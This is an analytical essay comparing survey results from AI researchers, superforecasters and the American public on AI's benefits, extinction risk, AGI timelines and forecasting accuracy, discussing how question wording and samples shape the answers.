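- The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also questions superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round of April and May 2026.

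None of these groups is a random sample of AI experts, since nobody has a complete list of them. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the researchers have no special skill at forecasting. The researchers know how AI works and how fast it has improved, which helps them predict what it will do next more than how governments, companies and criminals will use it.

### Who expects to benefit

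Pew's survey is the best direct comparison because it asked experts and a random sample of 5,410 American adults the same questions. The public answered in August 2024 and the experts between August and October.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
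| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

The expert sample had a larger share of men than the public, but this explains little of the gap in their views. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. Since the overall expert figure was 56%, about three-quarters of the experts who answered must have been men. Weighting men and women equally would lower that figure to about 50%, still almost three times the public's.

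The gap between public and expert views remains when people who were unsure are excluded. A third of the public weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them. Among those who chose, 36% of the public and 84% of experts expected a benefit.

Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology better. But many of them also earn a living from it, and people who expected AI to do good were probably more likely to enter the field. The survey can't separate these explanations. Where experts work seems to affect their trust in companies. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

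On some questions, the public was no more pessimistic than experts. 33% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, and about three-quarters of both groups expected fewer cashiers. The two groups also had similar views on regulation, with 56% of experts and about six in ten adults worrying more that the government would do too little than that it would do too much. Many experts therefore think AI will be good for the country and also want it regulated more strictly than they expect it to be.

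The size of the gap between experts and the public depends on which members of the public are surveyed. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, close to the share of experts in Pew's survey. Among the public, 42% of the panel's members expected a positive impact, compared with 17% of Pew's respondents. The different dates are unlikely to explain this, since American opinion of AI had, if anything, worsened between the two surveys. The answer options may have differed. People who agree to make repeated forecasts about AI may also like it more than other Americans do, or may have come to see it differently after months of thinking about it.

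### The chance of extinction

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers about the worst possible outcomes of AI. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same median six years later. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also included questions about extinction itself.

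| Probability that… | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. The second row should not exceed the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Each researcher saw only one of these questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the discrepancy shows that experts' estimates also depend on what a question brings to mind.

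The most quoted result of the 2023 survey is that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The range covers four questions: the three in the table and the broader one about extremely bad outcomes. The percentages are shares of researchers, though they are easily misread as the chance of extinction. Optimists also saw some risk. Of the 68% of researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

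Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how these questions frame the subject. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to criticism of its methods by pointing out that researchers gave similar answers to all four versions, which is good evidence that the exact wording didn't matter much. But all four versions named extinction and asked for a probability, so the similar answers can't show what researchers would say if nobody had raised the subject.

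UCL's survey asked researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. Another 4% mentioned the alignment and control of AI, which many people would count as part of existential risk. Karanam sees the results as correcting media hype about extinction. They show that few researchers worry most about extinction, but, as with voters, that doesn't mean the rest think it unlikely.

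### Two public estimates, 1% and 15%

Two American polls from 2023 suggest very different public estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In March, Public First asked 2,052 people how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In a Rethink Priorities survey of 2,407 people published in early June, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 15%. The researchers' usual median of 5% falls between the two, so it is unclear from these polls whether the public rates the risk higher or lower than researchers do.

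The time spans make the conflict worse. Any extinction before 2100 would also fall within Public First's hundred years, so Public First should have found the higher figure. If the risk were the same every year, a 15% chance over the 77 years to 2100 would mean a chance over 100 years of

1 − 0.85^(100/77) ≈ 19%

People take a question's time span into account when the difference is large. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Extinction is at least as likely over a longer span, so a longer span can't explain a lower answer.

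The answer format is a much better explanation. According to AI Impacts, Public First offered six options, and 1% was the third-lowest. If everyone had picked an option at random, the median would have fallen on the border between 1% and the next option up. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible could easily settle on 1% because it is near the middle of the list. The same person might say 10 or 20 if asked for any number from 0 to 100, because those seem small on that scale. If Rethink Priorities' respondents answered this way, the two polls could have recorded the same vague opinion.

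Question format can change estimates by far more than the fifteenfold gap between the two polls. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not.

Events may also have contributed. Public First ran its poll before the pause letter, and Rethink Priorities published its survey a few days after the extinction statement, which it also asked respondents about. But Rethink Priorities found almost no change in daily worry between April and June, so a real fifteenfold rise in the public's estimate is very unlikely.

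Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the difference between their answers and those of researchers partly to the self-selected audience, and partly to changes in the question and answer format and AI's progress since 2023.

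These results don't show whether the public's estimate is higher or lower than the experts'. The question given to researchers also covered permanent disempowerment, while the two polls covered only extinction, so identical answers wouldn't mean that both groups saw the same risk. A fair test would give both groups the same wording and answer options in the same month.

### When machines will do everything

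The public and researchers differed most clearly on timing. In GovAI's 2018 survey, the median American gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. GovAI defined this as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 did not expect the chance to reach 50% until 2061.

AI Impacts set a harder test than GovAI. It asked about machines that could do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, which could take years longer to achieve. That probably doesn't account for the whole 33-year gap, and the answer format doesn't help explain the rest. Researchers tend to give later dates when they are given a year and asked for a probability than when they are given a probability and asked for a year, and GovAI's result suggests it gave people a year.

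A simpler explanation is that many Americans had no idea and gave an answer close to fifty-fifty. Average answers in the same survey fell between 45% and 69% for risks as different as synthetic biology and natural disasters. But the public gave a similarly early date in another poll. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, found that 54% of voters expected artificial general intelligence within five years, again by 2028.

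The next table shows how researchers' forecasts changed. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | – | 2164 | 2116 |

Researchers' dates are no more reliable than their extinction estimates. Their dates for AI doing every task and AI doing every occupation are about 70 years apart, although the two achievements are nearly the same. The 2047 date combines answers to two question formats, one of which gave about 2040 and the other about 2057. The 13-year shift since 2022 is more reliable than either date, because AI Impacts asked in the same ways both times and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. AI Impacts'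 *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results of its next survey, in 2024, as "sooner than we thought".

By 2026, experts' forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) covered several decades. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for when they would agree, if they did so by then, was 2050. Someone who held both views would give only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and would not reach 50% until about 2057. The institute's definition of AGI left out physical work, which should have made the date earlier, but most of the panel could take time to be convinced after the technology arrives.

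Specialist forecasters gave much earlier dates that November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

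The Americans surveyed in 2018 may therefore prove closer to the truth than the researchers of 2016 and 2022. That wouldn't show that they understood AI better, because someone who answers "about fifty-fifty" to most questions will sometimes be more accurate than experts, particularly when the experts have been too cautious.

### Who has forecast AI's progress best

The public did worse on more specific forecasts. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the independent evaluator METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey began on 20 April, the best model could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. All three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and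 3.5 hours, and METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

Researchers have also greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress in some areas. In 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. About three years later, AI systems proved a series of long-open conjectures.

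In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd estimated that it had reached $100 billion by July.

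This is a good reason to trust experts more than the public about how fast AI will improve in the near future, but a weaker reason to trust them more about its dangers. Todd's scores reward people who expected fast progress during a period when progress was fast. Someone can be right about revenue and test results but wrong about whether AI will escape human control. Nobody can score extinction forecasts in the same way, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

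### Did concern rise when expert estimates did?

If the public were following experts, its concern should rise when experts expect more danger or expect powerful AI sooner. The table compares changes in public and expert views over roughly the same periods.

| Period | Experts | American public |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 or 2016 to 2022 or early 2023 | AI Impacts: date for machines doing every task hardly changed (2061 to 2060), median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% | Monmouth: worry about human existence rose from 44% to 55% |
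| 2022 to 2023 | AI Impacts: date moved from 2060 to 2047, median extinction estimates unchanged | Pew: more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52% |
| 2023 to 2024 | AI Impacts: AI expected "sooner than we thought" | YouGov: concern about AI ending the human race fell from 46% to 36% |
| 2025 to 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute: expected impact of AI by 2040 rose | Quinnipiac: more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% |

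The second period is the most informative, because researchers and the public were both surveyed before most people had heard of ChatGPT and again in 2023. If anything, researchers became less worried about catastrophe. The share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, a drop of more than twice the margin of error. AI Impacts recruited from more venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found this had little effect on opinion. A general increase in researchers' estimates of extinction risk therefore can't explain the public's 14-point rise in concern. People may have reacted to ChatGPT itself, or to the researchers who spoke out, who weren't typical of the field.

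In the third period, public concern about extinction moved in the opposite direction from experts' expectations. MarketingProfs reports that 36% of the 1,110 adults YouGov surveyed in late November and early December 2024 were concerned. The fall from April 2023 is about three times the margin of error. Concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Similarly, researchers who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities. Learning about the risks may make people more worried, or worried people may read more about them.

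The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better for comparison over the last period because many of the same people answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10.

| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
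| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Experts and superforecasters came to expect a larger impact from AI, while the public's expectations hardly changed. Over much the same period, many more Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good. If the panel's public members are at all typical, Americans became more negative about AI without expecting it to be much more powerful, so catching up with expert forecasts can't fully explain the shift.

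Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views. Yet the two American polls that repeated a general question about AI that month found no clear jump in negative opinion. Neither repeated a question about the probability of extinction.

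### Ahead, behind, or answering a different question?

The best argument that the public was ahead of experts is its support for slowing AI down. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster progress would. In some polls that year, about half of Americans or more already supported a pause. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The two surveys of researchers used different questions and samples, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction is plausible. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns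 that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

The two groups may still have had different reasons. The employees were worried about AI that automates its own research, while much of the public is worried about jobs and fake information. If someone supports a pause because of layoffs and a researcher later supports one because of self-improving AI, the first person didn't foresee the researcher's argument.

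Specialists also disagree about automating AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were divided over the risks and timing of such automation and whether it would lead to runaway improvement.

The public seems to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities are growing. Its forecast for when AI could complete eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts', and it expected AI to have less impact by 2040. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had had little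 exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety research. Those who know these ideas well may have studied them because they were already worried, so their higher risk estimates aren't necessarily the right benchmark either.

Much of the apparent disagreement, though, comes from comparing answers to different questions. Pew's 51% is the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI, while the researchers' 5% is a probability of disaster. A researcher who gives a 5% chance of extinction might still be excited about AI. When experts and the public rate the same specific risks, their answers are sometimes close. Both groups in Pew's survey worried about inaccurate information, and 86% of researchers in 2023 thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any of the ten other scenarios they rated.

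When Pew asked experts and the public the same question about AI and jobs, their answers differed by 25 points. The public has since become more pessimistic, and experts may have changed their minds too. Experts last answered the question in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work. Repeating the expert survey would show whether the gap has grown or whether experts have moved toward the public.
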